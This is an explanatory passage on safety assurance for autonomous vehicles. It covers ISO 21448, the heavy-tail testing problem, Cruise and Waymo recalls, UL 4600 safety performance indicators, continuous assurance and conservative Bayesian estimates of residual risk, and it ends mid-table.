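The standard's central term is "functional insufficiency", which covers two kinds of problem. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the engineers asked for. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified what it should do. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that works badly against the light. Either can have no effect until a "triggering condition" occurs, meaning a specific condition in a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. For the camera, this might be a low sun behind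 somebody crossing the road.

Engineers sort scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for the campus shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a student crosses at noon | Area 2: a student crosses in front of a low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: a kite passes overhead and the shuttle correctly ignores it | Area 3: a slackline hangs across the road |

Only an outsider could have filled in the bottom row, because a scenario becomes known as soon as a developer writes it down.

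The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them, which moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2. They then improve the sensors, restrict where the car may drive or make some other change, until those scenarios are safe enough to count as area 1. They evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring cars after customers start using them.

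*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) demonstrates the search for triggering conditions on automatic braking. The engineers describe the operational design domain, add one triggering condition and check whether the function still behaves safely. The hazards they look for are that the car might not stop before an obstacle or might brake hard for an object that isn't there. They don't assign an integrity level.

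Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem, but some crashes happen only when two conditions combine, such as low sun and a wet road. With 20 conditions there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Conditions can also be more common in some scenarios than in others. Suppose 2% of all driving is into a low sun and 1% is past a school at opening time. If these were independent, they would coincide in 0.02% of driving. But schools open in the morning, and if the sun is low for 30% of the driving past them, the two coincide in 0.3% of driving, 15 times as much.

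Critics of the standard mostly object that it leaves the hardest part, estimating residual risk, unresolved. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds no method or metric in it for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that some basic terms, such as "hazardous event", are ambiguous, so two companies could count different things and compare them with the same threshold. The 3/*n* rule also still applies, so it takes an enormous number of test miles to show that unknown scenarios rarely cause serious crashes.

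Even so, ISO 21448 is an important advance on the example in the GSN standard, which assumed that area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, was empty. A developer who follows ISO 21448 has to accept that area 3 exists and estimate its size.

### The heavy tail

How quickly area 3 shrinks depends on how the risk in it is distributed. In an invented example, a car initially meets a hazard it can't handle once every million miles, and engineers fix each hazard perfectly after the first encounter, which is a generous assumption. If there are *N* equally likely hazards, the chance that a particular one hasn't turned up after *m* million miles is e^(−*m*/*N*). On average, this is also the share of the original rate that remains.

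| Number of hazards | Share of the original rate left after 50 million miles | Average distance to the next unhandled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 148 million miles |
| 100 | 61% | 1.6 million miles |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.05 million miles |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 1.005 million miles |

A fleet with ten hazards and a fleet with ten thousand would have looked the same in the first million miles. If there are ten, the engineers have probably found them all by now. If there are ten thousand, they have fixed about 50 different problems, and although every fix worked, the car is almost as dangerous as before.

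Koopman has made this argument since *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. The talk compared 100 possible surprises with 100,000, again at one surprise per million miles overall. After a billion miles of testing, developers would have seen each of the 100 about ten times, but only 1% of the 100,000. Fixing that 1% would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

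Real hazards differ in likelihood. Suppose half the original rate comes from ten common hazards and half from ten thousand rare ones. After 50 million miles, the total rate has fallen to about 54% of the original. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rare hazards, and bringing the rate down to 25% would take nearly 14 billion miles. Developers who extrapolated from the early improvement would badly underestimate the miles needed. This is the "ceiling" in the title of Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He argues that a heavy tail (a very large number of individually rare events that together carry a lot of risk) could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also treat the long tail of improbable situations as a critical bottleneck.

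The argument's weak point is that it counts hazards separately and lets each repair fix only one. A car that learns to stop for any solid object in its path doesn't have to meet every kind of object first. Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's NASA slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Developers can roughly estimate this from how often the hazards they meet are new, but the answer will differ between cities and designs.

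Some repairs don't work, and many of the situations that cause trouble are ordinary. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be on the road, so a new combination of familiar things can be one. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. A training set might contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without teaching the software that difference.

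Companies handle many of these cases by having the car request help from a person in a remote centre. Koopman sees this as an admission that they can't train for everything, but thinks it's a reasonable solution if done safely. The car has to detect that it needs help, which is difficult because learned software tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The remote assistant then has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and respond correctly. Remote assistance also works better when the cars don't all request help at once. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections. The calculation above assumes that hazards arrive one at a time, but a power cut affects the whole fleet.

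### Software safety principles and learned components

A learned component also weakens the parts of a safety case that used to be routine. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a University of York paper for a 2026 symposium, analyses the gaps that developers would have to close before AI-based systems could reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional ones. Software safety is usually judged against the "4+1" principles, which an earlier group at York distilled from existing standards. Four are about the software, and the fifth is about how much confidence a developer needs in the other four. All five are harder to satisfy when the software learns from data.

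| Principle | Gap for learned software |
|---|---|
| Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | Nobody can write a complete definition of "pedestrian", so examples take the place of a requirement |
| Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into details | The details are in the training data, which may leave out raincoats without anyone noticing |
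| Show that the software satisfies the requirements | Tests cover a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to a picture can change the result |
| Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself could introduce | There is no readable design in which to look for mistakes |
| Match confidence in all this to the risk | Experts haven't agreed which evidence is sufficient for which level of risk |

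The first gap is the most serious, because the next two principles refer to the requirements. Software that meets the wrong requirements can still be dangerous, as MCAS was.

Engineers can get around some of these gaps with an older design that Koopman calls "doer/checker". The doer is a learned component that plans the car's path. The checker is a simple conventional program, developed to a high integrity level, that rejects any path outside a safe envelope. This works well for planning and control, but the checker still needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the same learned perception system as the doer, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the system has missed.

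The York group addresses this problem by basing the safety case on an explicit causal model of the world. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposed an early version, in which the model connects different categories of evidence. The newer work uses structured causal models to define requirements, analyse hazards, verify probabilistic guarantees and monitor the system while it runs.

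A small invented example shows the benefit. Suppose the sun is low at 3% of crossings, and the car detects a pedestrian late in one of 50 such cases, but in only one of 5,000 cases otherwise. The overall chance of a late detection is

0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0008

About three quarters of this comes from the low sun. A camera unaffected by glare would reduce late detections to about one in 5,000. A developer who looked only at correlations might notice that late detections cluster around eight in the morning and start the service at nine instead. That would help little in December, when the sun is still low at nine. Developers can also use the causal model to decide what the car should monitor. For example, the car can calculate the angle of the sun and slow down when the glare is likely to be bad.

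The model helps only with causes that somebody has included in it. Courtois found the same limit for proofs of completeness. In an article for the University of York, Jie Zou, who co-wrote the paper, asks the more general question of how anyone can know that a world model is adequate for safety assurance. A causal model at least gives reviewers specific assumptions to challenge, which is more than they get from a test score.

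The older methods remain useful because a robotaxi's brakes can still fail, and fault analysis is still the right way to deal with that. McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't overturn established safety principles, such as finding and eliminating single points of failure. They propose adding two processes to the conventional safety case, SACE for the whole autonomous system and AMLAS for its learned components. A team not involved in developing AMLAS has used it on an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians.

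Two of the eight phases of SACE address the open environment. In one, engineers identify hazards scenario by scenario, because a single list for all circumstances is unrealistic. In another, they work out how the system will stay safe outside its intended domain, since it will sometimes end up there and may have nobody to hand control to. Yet SACE's argument template includes the claim that the relevant operating scenarios have been "completely and correctly identified". The argument therefore still assumes completeness, but of scenarios rather than hazards, although the phase on leaving the domain gives some protection if that assumption is false. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't precise about how much evidence a case needs.

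### Failures of Cruise and Waymo cars

The recall reports that robotaxi companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) are evidence of the kinds of hazard developers miss.

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car drove into a bus in San Francisco, although it had recognised that the bus was articulated. According to Cruise, its software predicted how the rear half would move from the movement of the front half, and kept doing so after the front half was out of view. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 miles an hour. The false assumption was that predictions based on the front half would remain accurate enough for the rear half. Cruise updated the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles. The engineers could probably have foreseen this hazard, because articulated buses are common in San Francisco and they had already written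 software for them.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Its design also relied on the assumption that a car should clear the lane if it can still move after such a collision, and here that assumption failed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

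Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles by then, so test driving would probably not have found a hazard this rare. But people do get trapped under cars, and a paramedic involved in the hazard analysis might well have asked what the car does next. The need to check under the car before moving was foreseeable, even though the exact sequence of events was almost impossible to predict.

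On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles an hour. The pole stood at road level with no kerb around it. According to Waymo's recall report, the car hit the pole because the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the software had given the pole a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm hitting it would do. The designers had apparently relied on the map or the score to keep the car away from permanent objects, and both failed for this pole. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, corrected the score and improved the map. A year later it filed another recall, for 1,212 vehicles, because cars running its earlier software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Poles and chains are easy to foresee, but it is hard to think of every thin, stationary object a car might misjudge and the circumstances in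 which it would.

Almost any hazard looks obvious after a crash, so it is easy to conclude that the developers merely missed it. A fairer test is whether someone had the relevant knowledge beforehand and the developers could reasonably have asked for it. By that test, the developers missed all three of these hazards, and better hazard analysis might have caught them. This doesn't refute the heavy-tail argument, because there may be too many hazards for developers to identify them all, even if each one is foreseeable.

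Waymo's trouble with school buses is harder to excuse as a rare event. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and learner drivers have to know the rule. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo said the car had come out of a driveway at an angle from which it couldn't see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. In effect, the car treated the absence of a visible signal as permission to go. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of its school year, at least five of them after Waymo updated the software.

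In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. More violations followed, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The hazard was well known by then. The calculation above assumes that engineers fix a hazard perfectly once they have seen it, and here that assumption failed. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report that a school district's attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses hadn't worked. He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Such a model can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering effort, but when it learns unsafe behaviour, it can be very hard to work out which new examples would correct it.

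## Inductive safety cases and monitoring in the field

At step 9, the last on Koopman's path, engineers write an inductive safety case to decide whether to put the vehicle on the road, while admitting that their list of hazards is incomplete. They can allow for unknown hazards by, for example, keeping the risk from known ones below the total they consider acceptable. They also monitor the vehicle for precursors of failure so they can make repairs before anyone gets hurt.

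Treating incidents as chances to make repairs mostly requires a change of attitude. Koopman's keynote talk *Safety Performance Indicators and Continuous Improvement Feedback* (2022) described how the car industry had worked on the fiction that a vehicle, once sold, stays safe for its whole life. Any sign of a defect was therefore unwelcome, and companies were tempted to deny it or play it down to avoid a costly recall. Koopman wanted engineers to handle automatically generated incident reports as routine work. A car's software can make some adaptations itself, but he expected safety concerns to limit how far anyone can rely on that.

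### UL 4600

In April 2018, a month after the crash in Tempe, Michael Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research spoke at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the conversations that followed led to UL 4600, which UL published on 1 April 2020 with Koopman as the lead technical contributor. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a safety case that is built from claims and contains essentially everything that bears on safety. Companies can choose their own sensors, computers and tests, but they have much less freedom in how they explain why the result is safe.

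Each clause comes with "prompt elements", points for the writers to consider, graded from recommended to mandatory. One covers lightning striking a moving car, and another covers black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Writers can skip prompts that don't matter for their vehicle. The prompts preserve lessons from experience, much as a building code does, but the writers still have to find the answers themselves. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add hazards of their own to the lists.

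UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition of UL 4600 in March 2023. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web shop still listed it as the most recent edition, although UL had expected to update the standard about once a year. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not address the vigilance of a test operator like the one in Tempe. It requires a security plan but leaves out most other details of computer security.

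A company establishes conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be one of its own employees, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The company doesn't have to tell anyone the result, so the public may never learn whether a particular robotaxi conforms.

The standard deals with unknown hazards mainly through safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews the standard's clauses on these indicators. Developers must include indicators in the safety case and may not rely solely on those that count harm after it has happened. They must also record which version of the system each measurement comes from.

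### A claim, an indicator and a repair

Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting. "The camera misses 1% of pedestrians" isn't an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. A smooth ride through corners isn't one either, unless some claim about safety depends on it. Koopman credits much of the exact definition to Aaron Kane, who worked with him on the fly-fix-fly paper.

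A leading indicator gives warning before a loss, and a lagging indicator counts losses that have happened. The campus shuttle can have both. Suppose the university now runs four shuttles, each with a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A shuttle reacts to a person if at least two of its three sensors detect them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
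|---|---|---|
| Claim | The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | The shuttles hit at most one pedestrian or cyclist per million miles |
| What the engineers count | People detected by the lidar and the radar but not the camera | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists |
| Exposure | 20,000 pedestrians a week | 72,000 miles a year |
| Expected count if the claim is only just true | 20 a week | 0.07 a year |
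| Count that violates the threshold | 30 or more in a week | 2 or more in a year |

Missed pedestrians are hard to count because a shuttle doesn't record a person it fails to detect. Koopman suggests comparing redundant sensors, because when two of them report a person and the third doesn't, the third is probably wrong. This works only if the other two are right, and it can't count pedestrians whom all three sensors miss.

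The thresholds have to allow for chance. If the camera misses exactly 1 person in 1,000, a week with 30 or more misses will still occur about once a year, so the engineers are accepting roughly one false alarm a year. A threshold of 21 would cause a false alarm in more than four weeks out of ten. A violation is therefore strong evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

A company that sets its own thresholds may be tempted to make them lenient. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research laboratory TRL, describes a scheme in which a regulator develops the thresholds and the manufacturer is only consulted.

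The collision indicator is much weaker. Even if the claim is true, there is a 7% chance of at least one collision in a year, so one collision doesn't show that the claim is false, though it would be reason enough to investigate. A year without collisions is even weaker evidence. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the shuttles would have to drive three million miles without hitting anyone, which would take them about 42 years.

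In a wet week in November, the camera misses 64 people. Nobody is hurt, because the lidar and the radar outvoted the camera every time. Koopman warns against concluding that the design is therefore working and can be left alone. His example is a car with two computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes. The passengers notice nothing until both crash at once, which will happen much sooner than the designers calculated.

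The engineers look through the recordings and find that 45 of the 64 people were under umbrellas. The other 19 are about as many as they would expect in a normal week. None of the dummies in the track tests had an umbrella, so the safety case wrongly assumed that a shuttle that stops for these dummies will also stop for people.

That same day, they limit the shuttles to 8 miles an hour in the rain. Then they retrain the camera software with pictures of people under umbrellas and repeat the track tests with the dummies under umbrellas. They also correct the argument, which was based on the three sensors making mistakes independently. Rain can affect more than one sensor at a time, so the chance that two of them miss the same person may be higher than stated in the case. They add a separate indicator for wet weather, because in a mostly dry week the overall count could hide the problem.

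### Research on continuous assurance

In 2022, Johansson and Koopman proposed making this loop part of safety standards, including ISO 26262. They borrowed the idea from DevOps, a way of working in which software companies release frequent updates and learn from how each one performs in use. Standards would then link the safety case to engineering practices, and those practices to what happens on the road. Under their proposal, the first deployment must already be safe.

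The argument for using indicators is usually left unstated. Ratiu and colleagues wrote it out as a tree whose top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. That claim requires that the indicators cover the safety case well enough, that engineers collect and analyse violations in time, and that the response is adequate. They then raised eleven challenges to their own argument, for example that no set of indicators can cover an open environment, or that a warning may come too late for anyone to act on it.

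Their remedy is a second layer of indicators, called "meta-SPIs". One is violated when a loss occurs and none of the lower-level indicators gave warning. Another is violated when a new violation arrives before the engineers have finished analysing the previous one, which means they are falling behind. A third is violated when the same violation keeps occurring after a repair, which means the repair didn't work. It is sensible for a safety manager to check for all three problems, with or without a formal tree.

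*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses "practical drift", in which operators relax a precaution to save time after a period without accidents, then relax another if there is still no accident. The paper uses "dynamic assurance" to mean continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at no more than the approved level of risk.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of the runway. If the network loses its way, another mechanism is supposed to disengage it. Suppose this mechanism worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi runs under the same conditions. After deployment, the operator lets the network continue for longer before disengaging it, so that more aircraft can use the runway. The mechanism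 now fails in 4 of 10 runs, measured against the original requirement. Pooling the tests with the field data gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71

They also update how often the runway markings are obscured, from 10 in 200 runs to 14 in 210. The probability of leaving the side of the runway in their risk model then rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the baseline. The aircraft stays in the same category on the risk matrix used in aviation, so a manager who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and above the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway yet.

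Pooling old and new runs can hide a recent change, as these illustrative numbers show. If the markings were obscured in only 5% of runs, the chance of finding them obscured in 4 or more out of 10 would be about one in a thousand. Something had probably changed, but the updated estimate is only 6.7% because the 200 older runs outweigh the 10 new ones.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give up exact Bayesian updating in order to react faster. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

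belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This approach has been applied to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Some uncertainty was added by hand because the quality of the test data was unclear. While the car drives, belief increases gradually over stretches without violations, but a violation immediately moves some of it to disbelief, however good the earlier record was.

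Herd and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, where the exact position of every cone is known. On a real road, the engineers would need another way to find out what the software had missed. The method also assumes that successive stretches of driving are independent, which is doubtful when they include the same row of cones.

*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) derives the indicators to measure from the doubts about a safety case. For the shuttle, one doubt arose because all the dummies in the track tests wore high-visibility jackets. The matching indicator would count how often the camera misses people in dark clothes.

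Burton and colleagues at York call for assurance that is "effective and reflective". They suggest extensions to conventional assurance and claim only that combining these in one framework may partly narrow the gaps they describe.

This work includes little evidence from vehicles in service. Ratiu and colleagues have yet to validate their meta-SPIs, and Denney and Pai have a preliminary version of their method in a software tool. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) gives an industrial example, the "robot monitor" of the robotaxi company Zoox, which is intended to keep an overall assessment of a vehicle's health across its hardware and software. That is useful, but a claim in the safety case can be false even when the vehicle's hardware and software are working perfectly.

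### Comparison with drive, crash, fix

Step 9 differs from step 3 in more than its better instruments, although in both, engineers repair the vehicle after something goes wrong in the field. In the umbrella example, they made the repair before anybody was hit. They also had an argument to correct, and correcting it would lead them to other claims that rested on the same tests, such as the one about cyclists, who may be wearing rain capes. A developer who only fixes bugs has no argument to use for finding those related claims.

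The difference disappears if the leading indicators don't predict losses. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends comparing their predictions with actual losses and recalibrating the indicators. But a vehicle should be on the road only if serious losses are rare, so it will take years to find out that an indicator was useless.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a car could miss a warning sign that appears in time to prevent harm. Koopman counts traffic violations among the indicators that can predict harm, and driving past a stopped school bus without hitting a child is a clear example. Waymo's own monitoring may have detected the problem, but the cases that became public came from a bystander's video and a school district. A car that can't detect the bus's flashing lights may well record a legal pass, so a useful indicator needs a source of information other than the car.

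The violations continued after Waymo updated its software, which is what the meta-SPI for ineffective repairs is meant to detect. Ratiu and colleagues would respond to repeated violations by tightening restrictions on where and how the cars drive, and in the extreme case by grounding the fleet, but the company has to decide to take these steps, even when an indicator shows they are needed.

### Hazards that no claim mentions

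By definition, an SPI belongs to a claim. The original shuttle case had no claim about slacklines, so it had no indicator for them. An indicator can also miss cases in which its claim is false. If the camera and the lidar both fail to detect a person, the shuttle's count of missed pedestrians doesn't go up.

Broad claims help because they cover every hazard. Any injury, including one caused by a slackline, counts against the claim that "the shuttle is acceptably safe". But injuries are a lagging indicator, so they would reveal the slackline hazard only after someone had been hurt.

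Koopman's better answer is to measure surprises. A car can count how often it classifies an object with low confidence, or how often its classification of an object it needs to avoid changes. Uber's software in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of the woman with the bicycle in the last seconds before the crash. If Uber had been counting such changes on earlier trips, it might have noticed that its software had trouble with people who crossed mid-block. For the shuttle, the engineers could count jolts that the brakes and the road surface don't explain. If the first slackline it hit snapped without hurting anyone, the unexplained jolt would at least lead them to look at the video.

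Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) propose monitors that let a system recognise when it is exposed to a previously unidentified hazard and react immediately. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends that manufacturers look for unknown scenarios and unexpected responses across a whole fleet in daily operation.

All of these methods can detect a hazard only if it affects something they measure. A car that, with high confidence, classifies a flooded underpass as a wet road will detect no anomaly until it enters the water. Monitoring reduces the number of undetected hazards but can't show that none remain, so an inductive case still needs to allow for them.

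### Updates and old data

Butler and Finelli's objection to testing applies here, since every repair produces a new program. If the university updates its shuttles every month, they encounter about 80,000 pedestrians with each version, enough to measure the camera's performance. But they drive only about 6,000 miles per version, far too few to show anything about collisions. The more often a developer updates the software, the more the safety case depends on leading indicators.

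The safety case also has to be written faster. Cassel, Beckman and colleagues (2024), several of them from the truck maker Scania, point out in *DevOps Safety* that every release needs its own assurance and that much of the analysis is still manual. They estimate that combining frequent releases with traditional safety methods would mean lead times of many months at best and years at worst. They plan to generate the safety case automatically along with the software and to repeat only the checks that a change affects. This could save a lot of work in a modular design, but it is less promising for end-to-end learning, where retraining on school buses might also change how the car behaves near cyclists.

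*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to link proofs made during design to monitors on the running system and to the updates that follow. A persistent alert would lead engineers to the affected part of the argument, so they could renew the evidence there.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the argument should never be invalid after deployment. Taken literally, this condition would require the shuttles to stop as soon as the umbrella problem was discovered, because one of the premises was then known to be false. Limiting their speed in the rain would meet the condition without stopping them, provided the engineers can show that a slow shuttle is safe even with the faulty camera. They would need that argument on the day of the alarm, so it helps to prepare it in advance.

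Companies may be tempted to skip this work. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a literature review, finds from accident reports that some developers chose speed when it conflicted with safety. It also points out that DevOps doesn't prescribe a particular speed. A company can update its software more often than before and still wait for the safety case each time.

### The public as test subjects

People who walk past a robotaxi haven't agreed to help improve it. Johansson and Koopman's condition that the vehicle be safe from the start is meant to answer this objection, because the company then isn't using the public to find out whether the vehicle is safe. But a company that could establish safety beforehand would have little need for the field data.

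Koopman and Wagner addressed this problem in February 2020. The industry's usual goal was a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car is safer than a human driver. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), they argued that nobody can know this at the time of deployment, and that only years of accident data will settle it. Until then, the public has to trust the developer, and they proposed four questions for deciding whether that trust is justified:

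- Is the technology as safe as anyone can measure with simulation and testing?
- Has the developer applied enough engineering rigour, for instance by conforming to demanding standards?
- Is there a robust way to learn from experience on the road?
- Does the company have a transparent safety culture?

On this view, "initially safe" can only mean "apparently safe, after everything that can reasonably be done beforehand". This is a weaker standard than the phrase suggests, but still a demanding one. Uber would have failed it in 2018, at least on engineering rigour and safety culture.

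Companies often try to limit the risk by starting with a few cars and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Koopman's talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that this exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. Simple arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose ten cars drive a total of 10,000 miles with a new version and don't crash. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be 3 crashes per 10,000 miles. If the company then installs the version on a thousand cars, they will drive a million miles in the same time, and the crash-free first phase doesn't rule out 300 crashes. In general, if each phase has *k* times the exposure of the one before, a crash-free phase can't rule out 3*k* crashes in the next.

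Koopman suggests bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on the miles driven. The first few cars would then mainly check whether any claim in the argument is false. They can do this much better than estimate a crash rate, because they pass thousands of pedestrians for every crash they might have. The company still needs a good argument before the first car goes out, and it has to be willing to stop when an indicator is violated.

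That willingness is the least certain part. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety and that regulations placed no meaningful limits on them. A company can also easily claim a positive trust balance by describing its own engineering as rigorous and its culture as transparent. Outsiders could check the results more easily if they had the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) uses the mileage that Waymo publishes, but it notes that other operators of highly automated vehicles release little or nothing and that no national rule requires them to. Without the mileage, outsiders can't convert a company's collision count into a rate.

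## Estimating the risk from hazards not yet seen

An inductive safety case includes an allowance for hazards that nobody has listed. To decide how large it should be, analysts can estimate how likely the system is to get through its next year without a mishap of any kind, and how often its future problems will be of a new type. They can't estimate the probability of a particular hazard they haven't thought of.

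### Confidence that a system has no faults

The survival formula behind Rushby's explanation of the DO-178C levels can also show how experience changes confidence. Rushby writes it with p_nf, the probability that the software has no faults, and counts demands (occasions on which the system has to work, such as flights or shuttle trips) instead of hours. If a faulty system fails on any one demand with probability *f*, the probability of surviving *n* independent demands is

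p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − *f*)^*n*

Experience changes p_nf. Suppose the engineers of the campus shuttle start out 90% confident that it has no faults, and think that a faulty shuttle would have a mishap on one trip in 1,000. A faulty shuttle would have a chance of 0.999^3000, or 0.0497, of making 3,000 trips without one. If the real shuttle does so, Bayes' theorem raises their confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.9945

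Most of that increase depends on the guess about *f*. If a faulty shuttle has a mishap only once in 100,000 trips, it has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 trips without one, so a clean record raises the engineers' confidence only to 90.3%.

The meaning of "fault" matters too. Rushby says software fails when it violates its requirements, so a shuttle that meets every requirement but drives into a slackline hasn't failed. To cover unlisted hazards, the engineers have to count any mishap the shuttle causes as a failure, and any hazard it can't handle as a fault. A p_nf of 90% is then hard to reconcile with their 80% confidence in the list of hazards.

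In conventional software, p_nf comes from closely examining the requirements, the design and the code. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, points out that a machine-learning system has none of these to examine, only training data. Even for conventional software, he doesn't think a p_nf of 90% is enough by itself. If certifiers approved ten types of aircraft at that level, they could expect one to have faults, so they also need some assurance about how a faulty aircraft would behave.

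### Assuming the worst about the rest

Engineers who have seen no failures have little data for estimating *f*. The usual Bayesian approach is to choose a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of *f* before testing. People often choose one because it is mathematically convenient, and with so little data the choice can determine the estimate.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a value for p_nf, and use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer. The method comes mainly from Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that nobody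 can be certain of a claim about safety. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, supplied the version for systems that may have no faults.

Suppose that the shuttle has made 3,000 trips without a mishap, and the university wants to know its chances over the next 15,000. A fault that causes a mishap once in 100 trips would almost certainly have shown up already. One that causes a mishap once in ten million trips probably won't show up in the next 15,000 either. The worst fault is somewhere in between. With p_nf at 0.9, it causes a mishap about once in 8,100 trips, which gives it a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but only a 16% chance of staying hidden over the next 15,000. If the remaining 10% of the probability all belongs to faults like this, the chance of no mishap is

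(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69 × 0.16) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

Any other value of *f*, or mixture of values, gives a higher figure, so 94% is a guaranteed minimum if the 90% was right and the trips are independent.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs for different goals. The table gives the required p_nf.

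| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
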